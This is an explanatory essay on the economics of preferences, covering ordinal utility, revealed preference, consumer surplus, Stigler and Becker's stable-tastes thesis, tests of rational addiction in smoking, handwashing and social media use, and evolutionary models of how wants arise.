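# Where Preferences Come From: Fixed Tastes, Natural Selection and Marketing in Economics

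## What economists mean by a preference, and what it is to take it as given

Economists explain what people buy, how long they work and how much they save in terms of what people want and what prices, incomes and rules allow them to have. A *preference*, or *taste*, is a person's ranking of the options open to them. Most economic models take this ranking as given and work out how behaviour changes when prices or incomes do. Few of the people who build these models ask why a buyer ranks tea above coffee. Those who have asked trace the general shape of human wants to natural selection, or many particular wants to upbringing, markets and advertising. Their answers matter for prediction, because a forecast based on today's tastes goes wrong if tastes change. They also matter for judging welfare, or how well a person's life goes, because economists usually count people as better off when they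 get what they prefer.

### A ranking and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference is a comparison and that it belongs to somebody. Liking tea is a preference only if it means liking tea more than something else, such as coffee. Economists usually also require a person's ranking of options to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as milk, also ranks tea at least as high as milk.

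People break both conditions. Many could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. In a row of a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, a drinker who cannot taste a single extra grain may be indifferent between neighbouring cups but still firmly prefer one of the two end cups to the other. Where both conditions do hold over a finite list of options, an economist can summarise the ranking in a *utility function*, a rule that gives higher numbers to options the person prefers.

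People's choices depend on their beliefs, habits and moods as well as their preferences. A student may apply to medical school because she wants a high income and thinks doctors earn one. If she switches to engineering after learning that engineers earn more, she has changed her beliefs about pay but still ranks incomes the same way. A commuter who buys the same muffin every morning out of habit, without looking at the other trays, isn't comparing anything, and might rank the muffin third if he thought about it. A shopper who has just had bad news may buy nothing, then return with the usual list the next day, when the mood has passed.

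Preferences are most easily confused with needs. Hunger is a *need* that bread, rice or lentils would meet, while a *want* is the desire for one of them in particular. The American economist Frank Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, claimed that people of one social group will starve before they adopt the ordinary diet of another. That is surely too strong as a general rule, but Knight seems right that people consciously desire the kinds of food they know and give little thought to nourishment.

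The distinction between learning and a change in taste is not sharp. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of economic work on unstable preferences, notes that people may pick up information through experience without noticing. They may then be unable to tell whether they have learned something or their tastes have changed.

### From measurable pleasure to bare rankings

Economists of the late nineteenth century treated a utility number as an amount of something. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), described total utility as the pleasure or other benefit that a thing yields, and held that it grows more slowly than the stock of the thing. He did not think anyone could measure desire directly, so he measured it indirectly by the price a person would pay.

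The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed in 1909 that the theory of demand needs only the order of a person's preferences, not a measure of their strength. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, illustrate this with numbers. Five positions, each of which a person prefers to the one before, can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Every step up is worth the same in the first numbering, while the last step is worth three times the first in the second, yet both numberings fit the person's behaviour equally well.

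The reason is short. Suppose a buyer divides a fixed income between two goods, in quantities $x$ and $y$ at prices $p_x$ and $p_y$, so as to reach the highest value of a smooth utility function $u(x,y)$. If the buyer takes some of each, the best affordable combination satisfies

$$\frac{\partial u/\partial x}{\partial u/\partial y}=\frac{p_x}{p_y}.$$

The left side is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of the second good, per unit of the first, that would exactly compensate the buyer for losing a little of the first. If we replace $u$ with $v=f(u)$ for every combination, where $f$ is any smooth increasing function, both derivatives are multiplied by $f'(u)$. This factor cancels, so the buyer's purchases don't change.

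In *Value and Capital* (1939), Hicks took "given wants" to mean only a given scale of preferences, whereas in the older theory it meant a given intensity of desire for every collection of goods. On Hicks's definition, a buyer may want one collection more than another, but it need not make sense to say 5 per cent more. He appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that economists should leave out measurable pleasure because they can explain market behaviour without it. He did not claim to have refuted it, and allowed that anyone with other grounds for believing in it could keep it.

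Defining preferences as rankings of baskets of goods, rather than in terms of pleasure, greatly reduced what economists had to assume about the mind. It also made it easier to ignore where preferences come from. Pleasure has causes and a psychology, but a buyer who acts on a given ranking will respond to prices in the same way whether it came from genes, family or advertising.

### Reading preferences off choices

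In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to go further and leave the mind out of the theory altogether. Under *revealed preference*, an economist infers the ranking from what people choose. If someone takes one option when another was available, the economist concludes that they prefer the first. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left them better off.

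Suppose tea and coffee each cost 1, and a household with 10 to spend buys 6 units of tea and 4 of coffee. It could have bought 3 of tea and 6 of coffee for 9, but did not. The next year tea costs 2, and the household spends 12 on that second basket. Although it is spending more, an observer can conclude that it is worse off, because it chose the first basket when it could afford either. Its choices are consistent, because the first basket would now cost 16. If it bought the second basket when it could still afford the first, it would break what economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

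The inference holds only if the household has the same tastes in both years. If it has come to love coffee, it may be better off by its new ranking. If its choices violate an axiom, the cause could be either inconsistency or a change of taste, since both can produce the same pair of choices. Jacobs points out that economists can test stability and rationality only together.

Choices also depend on beliefs, so a person's choices can change when their preferences have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but on the next visit leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest may like tea just as much as before, but has learned something about the host from the new offer. People also have preferences about matters they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win.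 For such reasons, most economists have not followed Samuelson in defining preference as choice. They treat a preference as a ranking in the mind and choices as evidence of it, though a minority still holds that economics should not concern itself with mental processes.

### What "given" can mean

Milton Friedman offered the best-known reason for not asking where the ranking comes from. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, Friedman described a division of labour in which the formation of wants is "the province of the psychologist" and the economist traces the consequences of whatever wants people have. This division is compatible with tastes that change every week, as long as explaining the change is a job for psychologists. It works much less well if prices, products and advertisements are among the causes, because an economist cannot trace the consequences of an advertising campaign without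 studying its effect on wants.

Knight had already argued in 1922 that wants make poor scientific data because it is in their nature to grow and change, and that what is constant over a short period may have to be treated as a variable over a long one. He cited the economist J. M. Clark's remark that within a single firm "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". Marshall had stated his law of diminishing utility for people as they are, allowing no time for their tastes to change, so he did not count it as an exception that people who hear more good music come to want more of it.

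So "preferences are given" can mean at least four things, and writers who use the phrase do not always say which they have in mind:

1. Preferences are stable. A person's ranking stays the same over the period under study.
2. Preferences are alike. Different people share the same ranking.
3. Preferences have an outside origin. Their causes lie outside the model and nothing inside it can change them, which is what economists mean by *exogenous*. *Endogenous* preferences change with the prices, goods, institutions or advertising that the model studies.
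4. Preferences have authority over welfare. A person's own ranking is then the right *welfare standard*, the measure by which to judge a change better or worse for that person.

George Stigler and Gary Becker later argued that preferences are both stable and similar across people, while J. K. Galbraith denied that they originate outside the economy, charging that producers create wants. Some of these claims can be true of a preference when others are false. The human taste for sugar is stable, nearly universal and inherited, but it is a poor guide to how much sugar is good for someone who can easily buy it.

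Each claim can also hold without the others. A smoker may stay loyal to one cigarette brand for fifty years, although an advertisement began the attachment, few other people share it and it shortens the smoker's life. Before Christmas every child in a class may want the same heavily advertised toy, but by February all of them may be bored with it and wish they had asked for something else. Some people with iron deficiency crave soil. The cause is in the body, but most people never feel the craving, treatment usually ends it, and eating soil can make them ill. A concert hall's free tickets may turn someone into a lover of string quartets. That taste is new, the neighbours do not share it, and a seller set out to create it, but the evenings at the hall may be the best of that person's week.

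Welfare economics relies mostly on the claim of authority, that people's preferences determine what is good for them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) says that philosophers and welfare economists commonly infer people's preferences from their choices, and often take people to be well off to the extent that those preferences are satisfied. The related political principle of *consumer sovereignty* holds that consumers' own choices should decide what is produced and what counts as good for them. One can accept the part about production, perhaps out of distrust of officials, and still doubt the part about welfare.

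Pareto's defence of the individual's judgement covers only likes and dislikes. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote his reply to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had argued that people who serve the enjoyment of others stay better able to enjoy things themselves. Pareto imagined a man who has tried giving half his chicken to a neighbour and reports that he enjoys it more when he eats it all. Nobody can prove to this man that he feels otherwise, since "the individual is the sole judge of what he likes or dislikes". But a man who knows whether he likes spinach can still be quite wrong about what it does for his health.

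In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), Tibor Scitovsky argued that economists had no scientific basis for the wider assumption that whatever consumers do must be best for them. The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* illustrates his case with people who watch too much television when they could be reading great literature. The example is weak, since it may show only that the critic prefers books. A harder problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Amartya Sen, is that people also choose out of concern for others or a sense of justice. Someone who gives up a holiday to pay for a stranger's operation does what she prefers, but it would be odd to infer that she must be better off. If preference includes everything that moves people to choose, it is too broad to measure their welfare.

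### Consumer surplus

Economists put authority into numbers with Marshall's idea of *consumer surplus*: the most a buyer would have paid for a purchase, less what the buyer did pay. Suppose a buyer would pay at most 10 for one unit of a good, 7 for a second and 4 for a third, and the price is 5. The buyer takes two units and leaves the third, which is worth less to the buyer than it costs. The surplus is

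$$(10-5)+(7-5)=7.$$

Marshall gave a longer example of a man who would pay 20 shillings for his first pound of tea in a year, then 14, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 shillings for the next six. At a price of 2 shillings a pound, he buys seven pounds for 14 shillings. They are worth at least 59 shillings to him, so his surplus is at least 45. This surplus is measured in money, so the idea doesn't require pleasure to be measurable. A person's ranking of combinations of tea and money is enough to determine the most he would pay.

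The subtraction uses the buyer's valuations at one moment and doesn't depend on where they came from. But to call the 7 a benefit, an economist needs grounds for treating those valuations as a guide to what is good for the buyer. Marshall recognized this. He assumed that satisfaction matches "fairly well" what the buyer expected, and conceded in a note that some desires come from habit and that others "are morbid and lead only to hurt". Since nobody could measure either the desire or the satisfaction, he used price as a proxy for both.

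Comparing two dates requires stable preferences. If the price falls to 3, the buyer also takes the third unit and the surplus rises to $7+4+1=12$, a gain of 5. This gain is correct only if the buyer would still be willing to pay 10, 7 and 4 for the three units after the price falls.

Adding up consumer surplus across many buyers requires assuming that a unit of money counts equally whoever holds it, but not that the buyers are alike. Marshall thought a pound's worth of satisfaction was much greater for a poor man than for a rich one, and warned that comparing tea with champagne without correcting for this would give a badly wrong result. He also thought that most events in economics affect all classes in about equal proportions, which is convenient but not obviously true. Anderson and Engers report in *Consumer Surplus* that modern critics say the measure gives too much weight to the preferences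 of the wealthy, while defenders use it to measure efficiency and deal with distribution separately.

Surplus is calculated the same way wherever a buyer's valuations come from. A buyer who got them from a seller's poster has a surplus of 7, like anyone else with the same valuations. But suppose that before the seller put up the poster, this buyer would have paid only 4 for a first unit. The buyer would then have bought nothing and had no surplus, so the 7 measures how well the seller has met a want that the seller also created.

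## Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought that economists are far too quick to say that tastes have changed, for example when a buyer who would once have paid 4 for something becomes willing to pay 10. Most people take the Latin proverb in the title, "there is no disputing about tastes", as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that people do not argue over tastes for the same reason that they do not argue over the Rocky Mountains: both will still be there next year, and both are the same for everyone.

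### Why look for prices first

Stigler and Becker begin by arguing that an appeal to tastes ends economic inquiry. If an economist says that one country drinks more wine than another because its people like wine more, any further explanation is left to psychologists or anthropologists. *Accounting for Changes in Tastes* describes how often researchers make this appeal in statistical work on demand. They fit equations to prices and quantities, find trends that the equations do not explain, and conclude that tastes must have changed.

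Prices and incomes are better explanations than tastes because economists can often measure them and economic theory limits the effects they can have. When a good's price rises, other things equal, people should buy less of it. A change of taste could raise or lower purchases by any amount, so it is consistent with any outcome. Stigler and Becker therefore proposed that researchers keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, including prices that don't appear on a label, even when the search is long and frustrating.

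Stigler and Becker wrote that nobody could prove directly that everyone has the same tastes, and asked economists to judge the thesis by how much it explains compared with the alternative. They also admitted that anyone could quickly list facts it does not yet explain, such as why polygynous societies are so rare in the modern era.

This seems sound as advice about where to start, since an economist can look for other explanations first without denying that tastes differ. But Stigler and Becker went further and said that an economist who follows their approach never reaches the point of attributing a difference to taste, which leaves the search for other explanations without a stopping point. They also said that no significant behaviour had ever been illuminated by assuming that tastes differ. Their position fits awkwardly with their remark that they would welcome an explanation of why some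 people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### Making things at home

To find hidden prices, Stigler and Becker relied on a theory of *household production*. In this theory, people buy goods to make the things they value, which Stigler and Becker call *commodities*. A good dinner, for example, takes groceries, an hour in the kitchen and some knowledge of cooking. Nobody sells the finished commodity, so it has no market price, but it does have a *shadow price*, the full cost to the household of making one more unit. Two households that pay the same for a chicken may face very different shadow prices for a good dinner if one cook has less time or skill than the other.

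They tried the theory on Marshall's remark that hearing good music makes people want more of it. Their listener has a fixed utility function

$$U=U(M,Z),\qquad M=M(t,S),$$

where $M$ is music appreciation, $Z$ is everything else, $t$ is time spent listening and $S$ is *consumption capital*, the skill that past listening and education have built up. More skill means that the listener gets more out of an hour.

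Some numbers make the mechanism clearer. Ignore for the moment the value of practice as an investment, and suppose that an hour yields $S$ units of appreciation and costs the listener $w$ in lost earnings. A unit of appreciation then costs $\pi=w/S$. Suppose also that demand for appreciation has a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, which means that a 1 per cent rise in its cost cuts the amount demanded by about $\varepsilon$ per cent. For some constant $k$,

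$$M=k\pi^{-\varepsilon},\qquad t=\frac{M}{S}=k\,w^{-\varepsilon}S^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

Suppose an hour of listening costs 20 and practice doubles the listener's skill from 1 to 2. The cost of a unit of appreciation falls from 20 to 10. If the elasticity is 1.5, the listener consumes $2^{1.5}=2.83$ times as much appreciation. Each unit now takes half as long, so hours of listening rise by a factor of 1.41. The neighbours see someone who goes to more concerts and seems to be growing fonder of music, but the utility function has not changed.

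With an elasticity of 0.5, appreciation rises to only 1.41 times its earlier level, and hours fall to 0.71 of what they were. So practice leads to more listening only if demand for appreciation is elastic, with $\varepsilon$ above 1, a condition that Marshall's remark does not suggest.

Heroin works the other way round, because past use lowers the euphoria a user gets from a dose. Suppose this doubles the cost of a unit of euphoria, and the elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5. Euphoria falls to 0.71 of its earlier level, but each unit now takes twice as much of the drug, so drug use rises to 1.41 times what it was. If the elasticity were 1.5, drug use would fall instead. Stigler and Becker concluded that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost, whereas economists had thought that addiction made demand for heroin insensitive to price.

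In the full model the listener also looks ahead. An hour of listening today makes music easier to appreciate in later years, and this future benefit lowers today's shadow price. The benefit is largest for the young and shrinks towards nothing near the end of life. A student may therefore have good reason to sit through operas that are not yet much fun. For heroin the later effect is harmful, which raises today's shadow price, and someone who foresees it may never start. Stigler and Becker added that a person who foresees the harm accurately and uses heroin anyway is better off than if somebody had prevented it. This conclusion follows from their assumptions, but it depends heavily on the assumption of accurate foresight.

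### Custom and fashion

Stigler and Becker explained custom as a saving on decisions. Suppose a search for the best price costs $C$ and finds a price $p$, and that the price at the chosen shop then creeps up by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase. The cheapest policy is to search again after roughly

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases. If a search costs 9, the good costs 50 and the price creeps up by 1 per cent each time, the shopper should look around once every six purchases. In between, the shopper looks like a creature of habit. Similarly, old people may change their ways less than the young when the world changes because they own more skills that suit the old conditions and have fewer years in which to profit from new ones. Their tastes need not be any more rigid.

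Stigler and Becker explained fashion by a stable desire for social distinction, even though new clothes seem to attract people simply by being new. In their account, fashionable goods are one way to produce that distinction. This explains why there are fashions in dresses but not in car pistons, which nobody sees. It also explains why people feel forced to keep up, because when others spend more on distinction, anyone who doesn't spend more loses some. It does not explain why particular styles, such as bustles, became fashionable. Stigler and Becker also held tastes fixed when they explained advertising, which they treated as a change in what households believe they get from a product.

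### Taste change under another name?

Nobody can see music capital. Mises Daily, a publication of the free-market Mises Institute, carries the complaint that Stigler and Becker have merely replaced one unobservable thing with another. A line of algebra shows how much force this has. Substitute the production of appreciation into the utility function, and write the result as a ranking of hours and other things:

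$$V(t,Z;S)=U\big(M(t,S),Z\big).$$

$V$ changes whenever $S$ does, even though $U$ never changes. Someone who sees only hours and money spent cannot tell whether the listener has become more skilful at producing appreciation or fonder of music. *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* presents a model of the same kind as Stigler and Becker's but calls the process a change of taste. In both models, cultivation leads to more consumption if the underlying demand is elastic.

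Whether preferences are stable depends partly on what they are preferences for. The listener's ranking of market goods is endogenous, since it responds to past purchases, while the deeper ranking of music appreciation and other commodities is exogenous. To forecast ticket sales, a concert hall needs to know how listeners' ranking of market goods changes.

A determined theorist can defend the idea of a shared deeper ranking against any evidence. For example, coriander tastes of soap to some people. A theorist could say that they have the same tastes as everyone else but are very inefficient at producing flavour from coriander. It is hard to think of an observation that would rule this out, or to see what anyone learns from it. Becker (1996), *Accounting for Tastes*, made such explanations easier by giving each person a stock of personal capital from past experience and a stock of social capital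 from the influence of others. Each stock that economists add without measuring it makes the theory easier to fit to whatever people do.

If someone does measure the capital, however, the theory can be refuted. In the music example, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of an hour of listening changes hours by about $-\varepsilon$ per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in skill changes them by about $\varepsilon-1$ per cent, so the two responses must add up to $-1$. The exact figure depends on the simple form of the example, but a theory in which listening just makes people fonder of music gives no reason to expect the responses to be linked. A researcher could check for the link by testing listeners' musical skill every year. Stigler and Becker made a similar proposal, to estimate the elasticity from changes in the cost of time and goods and then use it to tell helpful addictions from harmful ones.

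*De gustibus est disputandum* (Emmett, 2006) objects to treating tastes like mountains at all. It is a reply to Stigler and Becker in the manner of Frank Knight, who had taught Stigler at Chicago. Emmett first presented it in 1995, at a conference session on whether economists can separate facts from values. The title drops the "non" from the Latin proverb, so that it means "there is disputing about tastes." If Knight was right that wants by their nature grow and change, people who argue about what is worth wanting are not making a mistake, and an economist who holds tastes fixed leaves out something they are trying to do.

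### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, derived a prediction that data could contradict. In their model a person's utility at any moment depends on ordinary consumption $y$, current use $c$ of an addictive good and a stock $S$ that past use has built up. Leaving aside anything the person spends on changing the stock directly, it grows with use and wears off at a rate $\delta$:

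$$u=u(y,c,S),\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=c-\delta S.$$

The person knows all this and makes one consistent plan for life. A good is addictive for someone if using more of it now leads them to use more later. So if people expect the price to rise next year, they should cut down this year.

A small example shows why. Suppose a smoker plans for two years and smokes $x_1$ packs a week in the first and $x_2$ in the second. A pack costs 4 in the first year and $p$ in the second. Measured in money, the smoker's benefits less costs are

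$$\Big(10x_1-\tfrac12x_1^2-4x_1\Big)+\Big(10x_2-\tfrac12x_2^2+\tfrac12x_1x_2-6x_1-p\,x_2\Big).$$

The term $\tfrac12x_1x_2$ is the habit, which makes a pack in the second year worth more to someone who smoked in the first. The term $6x_1$ is the delayed harm. The best plan has $x_1=\tfrac12x_2$ and $x_2=10-p+\tfrac12x_1$. If the price stays at 4, the smoker has 4 packs a week in the first year and 8 in the second. If the smoker knows that the price will rise to 7 in the second year, he has 2 and then 4. First-year smoking halves before the price rises, because there is less reason to build up a habit that will be expensive to keep. A myopic smoker, who ignores the second year when choosing in the first, smokes 6 packs a week in the first year whatever $p$ is.

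Becker and Murphy used this to answer the charge that they had only changed the language. In several rival theories, a person has two selves that fight for control, and one might join Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a person makes a single plan for present and future use. They also concluded from this theory that strong addictions end abruptly, and that a permanent price rise reduces use more than a temporary one. They answered the complaint that real addicts are miserable by arguing that people often become addicted because of a death or a divorce, and would be even unhappier without the drug.

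Becker and Murphy's model departs from part of the 1977 thesis. Stigler and Becker noted that stable tastes, strictly applied, rule out caring less about a pleasure because it lies in the future. Becker and Murphy allow people to be impatient and to differ in how impatient they are, so that the more impatient are more prone to harmful addictions. They also suggested that someone with few years left has less future to worry about, and so may act impatiently without being impatient. That would fit with stable tastes, but on its own it would make the old more short-sighted than the young. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger smokers behave much more myopically than older ones, and the less educated more than the educated, which looks more like a difference in tastes.

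### Cigarettes and milk

Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the prediction on cigarettes, using data from American states from 1955 to 1985. Sales were lower when the price was going to rise the following year. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, showed that this result was fragile. Smokers could hardly have known next year's price, since states enacted only 8 of the 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect. When Gruber and Köszegi replaced prices with taxes and allowed each state its own trend, the effect changed sign.

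The standard test can also give false positives. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and found that all three appeared to be rationally addictive. Simulations showed that the test tends to give this result whenever consumption changes slowly from one period to the next, as it does for many goods that nobody craves. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the problem to the usual equation, which explains today's consumption partly by tomorrow's. Using the same Canadian data, they estimated a different equation, with past consumption and past, present and future prices, and found that cigarettes still appeared rationally addictive but milk, eggs and oranges did not. This defends the theory against the milk result, but it also means that many earlier confirmations provide little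 support for it.

Gruber and Köszegi's own test used the months between the enactment of a cigarette tax and the day it took effect. They measured smoking from birth records, which list how much each mother smoked and cover about 5,300 births on average for each state and month. Mothers smoked less once a state had enacted a tax increase, even before it took effect. Sales figures were unsuitable for this test because smokers stock up before a tax rises. In California, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before the tax rose from 10 to 35 cents. Stockpiling makes purchase records harder to interpret in general. Gordon and Sun, in *Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction*, point out that people who have stocked up buy less next time, while addiction makes people buy more, and they found both patterns in cigarette purchases.

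This is good evidence that some smokers look ahead, although new mothers are not typical smokers, but it is weak evidence for Becker and Murphy's model in particular. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers also look ahead but keep putting more weight on the present than they had planned to, and they could not distinguish between the two models with their data. Other evidence favours the second model. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of these had quit by then.

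### Soap and smartphones

An experimenter can announce a future change to some people and not to others, which removes most of the difficulties with cigarette data. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, did this with handwashing in rural India. They gave households soap dispensers with hidden sensors. Some households also received regular reports on their washing, and some received tickets to exchange for household goods. According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), households with tickets washed at dinnertime on 62 per cent of days, compared with 36 per cent for those with only a dispenser. The ticket households kept washing more for several months after the tickets stopped.

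To test foresight, the experimenters told some households two months in advance that reports or extra tickets were coming. According to an earlier version of the study, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, households that expected reports washed 39 per cent more than similar households that did not, and the gap widened as the date approached. Households that expected three times as many tickets washed no more than others. The experimenters attribute this to the small effect of the extra tickets when they came, about 8 per cent, which left households little to prepare for. That is reasonable, but it means the support for rational habits comes only from the reports.

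A study of social media gave a less favourable result. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut back over three weeks. They told these participants about the bonus three weeks before it began, so they could see whether the participants cut back early.

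While the bonus lasted, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. So past use affected later use, much as a theory of consumption capital would predict. But in the three weeks of waiting for the bonus to start, use fell by only about 5 minutes a day, which is 12 per cent of what the experimenters' model predicts for people who fully take their habits into account. Most of this fall came early in the wait, whereas a forward-looking person would have cut back most towards the end.

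When asked to predict their own future use, participants with the bonus correctly expected its effect to outlast the payments. They knew about the habit, so ignorance does not explain why they did not act on it.

The experimenters also gave a separately chosen 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Nobody paid them to use it, yet 78 per cent still had binding limits in the final weeks, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who followed a single consistent plan would not pay to restrict themselves. In the experimenters' model, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, which a Brookings (2026) policy brief on the experiment rounds to about a third. That estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand, and the participants were volunteers in the first months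 of the coronavirus pandemic. The weak response to the announcement does not depend on the model in the same way, and it is more damaging for Becker and Murphy.

The experimental evidence is much less damaging for Stigler and Becker. The experiments test whether people foresee their habits and act on what they foresee, and someone with perfectly stable tastes can fail that test. Allcott and colleagues use a fixed utility function that includes a stock of past use, and they add temptation and inattention to it. Passing the test would not have shown that tastes are stable either, since a person may foresee that concerts will change what they like. This is Jacobs's point that economists can test stability and rationality only together. Becker and Murphy conceded that even someone who completely ignores the future fits their formal definition of a rational person.

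*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), which shares its title with the 1977 article, reports a more direct test of stability, an experiment that randomly changed the opportunities open to some participants and measured their attitudes over time. People differed considerably from one another at any one time, which is evidence against the claim that everyone's tastes are alike. Their attitudes to risk and competition were consistent with a stable ranking whose expression depends on circumstances. Their confidence seemed to depend on their past experiences, which a follower of Stigler and Becker could call capital and a critic could call a change of taste.

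## Why natural selection would produce wants at all

Stigler and Becker believed everyone shares a stable ranking of the things they ultimately value, but they did not explain how people came to have it. Natural selection could have produced this ranking. If children tend to inherit their parents' tastes, the tastes that lead people to have more surviving children will spread. The *fitness* of a trait is how fast its carriers multiply compared with others. Selection easily explains why people prefer bread to gravel. It is harder to explain why they care about bread for its own sake, since eating adds to fitness only by helping them survive and have children.

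### The owner and the manager

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager, an analogy they take from the economist Ken Binmore. The owner knows what has been profitable over the years but spends little time in the shop, while the manager knows today's customers and suppliers. So the owner offers a contract that rewards profit and lets the manager decide how to earn it. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, with the owner as principal and the manager as agent. In the biological case, a utility function takes the place of the contract. Selection produces it without knowing or designing anything, because people whose tastes served them badly left fewer descendants. The tastes that remain reflect what worked for many generations of ancestors.

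A small version of Robson and Robalino's foraging model shows what each side contributes. Suppose a forager who eats $f$ units of fruit and $n$ of nuts has surviving children at a rate of $\sqrt{fn}$, so she needs both foods. An hour by the river yields 4 units of fruit or 1 of nuts, and an hour on the hill yields 2 of fruit or 3 of nuts. If she spends half of each hour picking fruit by the river and half gathering nuts on the hill, her rate is $\sqrt{2\times1.5}=1.73$.

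The next year the yields of the two places swap. A forager with an inborn instruction to pick fruit by the river and gather nuts on the hill now manages only $\sqrt{1\times0.5}=0.71$. One with an inborn taste for a mixed diet still reaches 1.73, because she can see where the fruit is and go there. She doesn't need to know why a mixed diet is good for her, which would be hard to learn from her own experience.

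A utility function is also more compact than a list of instructions. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that the list would need an entry for every pair of options. Twenty foods make 190 pairs, but a utility function ranks them all with 20 numbers. When the right response never changes, a reflex such as blinking is enough without a want.

### Why people don't simply want children

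People who wanted only to have as many descendants as possible would be free to choose how. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that such people, if they fully understood how the world works, would do better than people with a taste for food and sex. The case for other wants therefore depends on what people don't know and can't easily learn.

Robson and Robalino illustrate the difficulty with two options. Option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1. Option B gives 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. Someone who cares only about offspring tries each once, keeps the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A wins with probability 4/9, B wins with probability 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9, so this person ends up with A only 2/3 of the time. The average number of offspring is

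$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac53+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac43=\tfrac{14}{9}\approx1.56,$$

compared with $5/3\approx1.67$ for someone born preferring A.

This small difference compounds. In each generation, the ratio of people born preferring A to experimenters grows by a factor of 15/14. After 20 generations the ratio is about four times what it was at the start, and after 100 it is about a thousand times. Even someone who tries each option three times still picks the wrong one about 21 per cent of the time, and few people have enough children to try each option that often.

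Robson compares inherited tastes to the scores in Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. The program could not calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it scored the pieces and positions it could reach within a few moves. Capturing pieces doesn't in itself win the game, but it is a good sign of who will win. Food and sex are similarly good signs of reproductive success. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. Mutation and selection can fairly easily strengthen or weaken sexual desire, but it would be vastly harder for them to produce people born knowing that figure and how it varies with age and health.

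Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out what the resulting utility function might look like. In their model it can take the form

$$U=y+\alpha(x,s),$$

where $y$ is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, $x$ is what the person does, and $s$ is information that has stayed true over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The second term makes up for the person's ignorance of $s$. Someone with this utility function will give up some expected offspring for more food, even though the function evolved because it led to more offspring.

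Rayo and Robson see evidence of such trade-offs in the *demographic transition*, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell. If people cared only about offspring, they would probably spend much of the extra income on having more children. This evidence is only suggestive, because parents who have fewer children may be giving each a better start. Contraception is perhaps a clearer case, since couples use it to have sex without having children.

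### A scale that moves

Sugar can be better than starch for every human being, but how much better a given amount should feel may depend on what a person is used to. Robson and Robalino compare the problem to measuring a voltage. If the meter's range is set too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is set too low, the needle hits the stop. In their account, the brain has a similar problem because its signals are noisy and it can't distinguish finely between rewards across every possible range at once. Their solution is *adaptive utility*, in which the brain's scale for valuing rewards adjusts to the range of outcomes a person meets.

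In their model, each reward has a value between 0 and 1, but a person notices only which of several bands it falls into. $N$ thresholds divide the range into $N+1$ bands. Offered two rewards at random, she takes the one in the higher band. If both fall into the same band, she guesses and is wrong half the time. If a reward falls into band $i$ with probability $p_i$, her error rate is

$$\tfrac12\left(p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_{N+1}^2\right).$$

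The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each is then $1/(N+1)$, and the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)}.$$

She is wrong a quarter of the time with one threshold at the median, and one time in twenty with nine thresholds that divide the rewards into ten equally likely bands. The error rate also depends heavily on where the thresholds are. A single threshold with 90 per cent of rewards below it gives an error rate of $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01)=0.41$, which is not much better than guessing.

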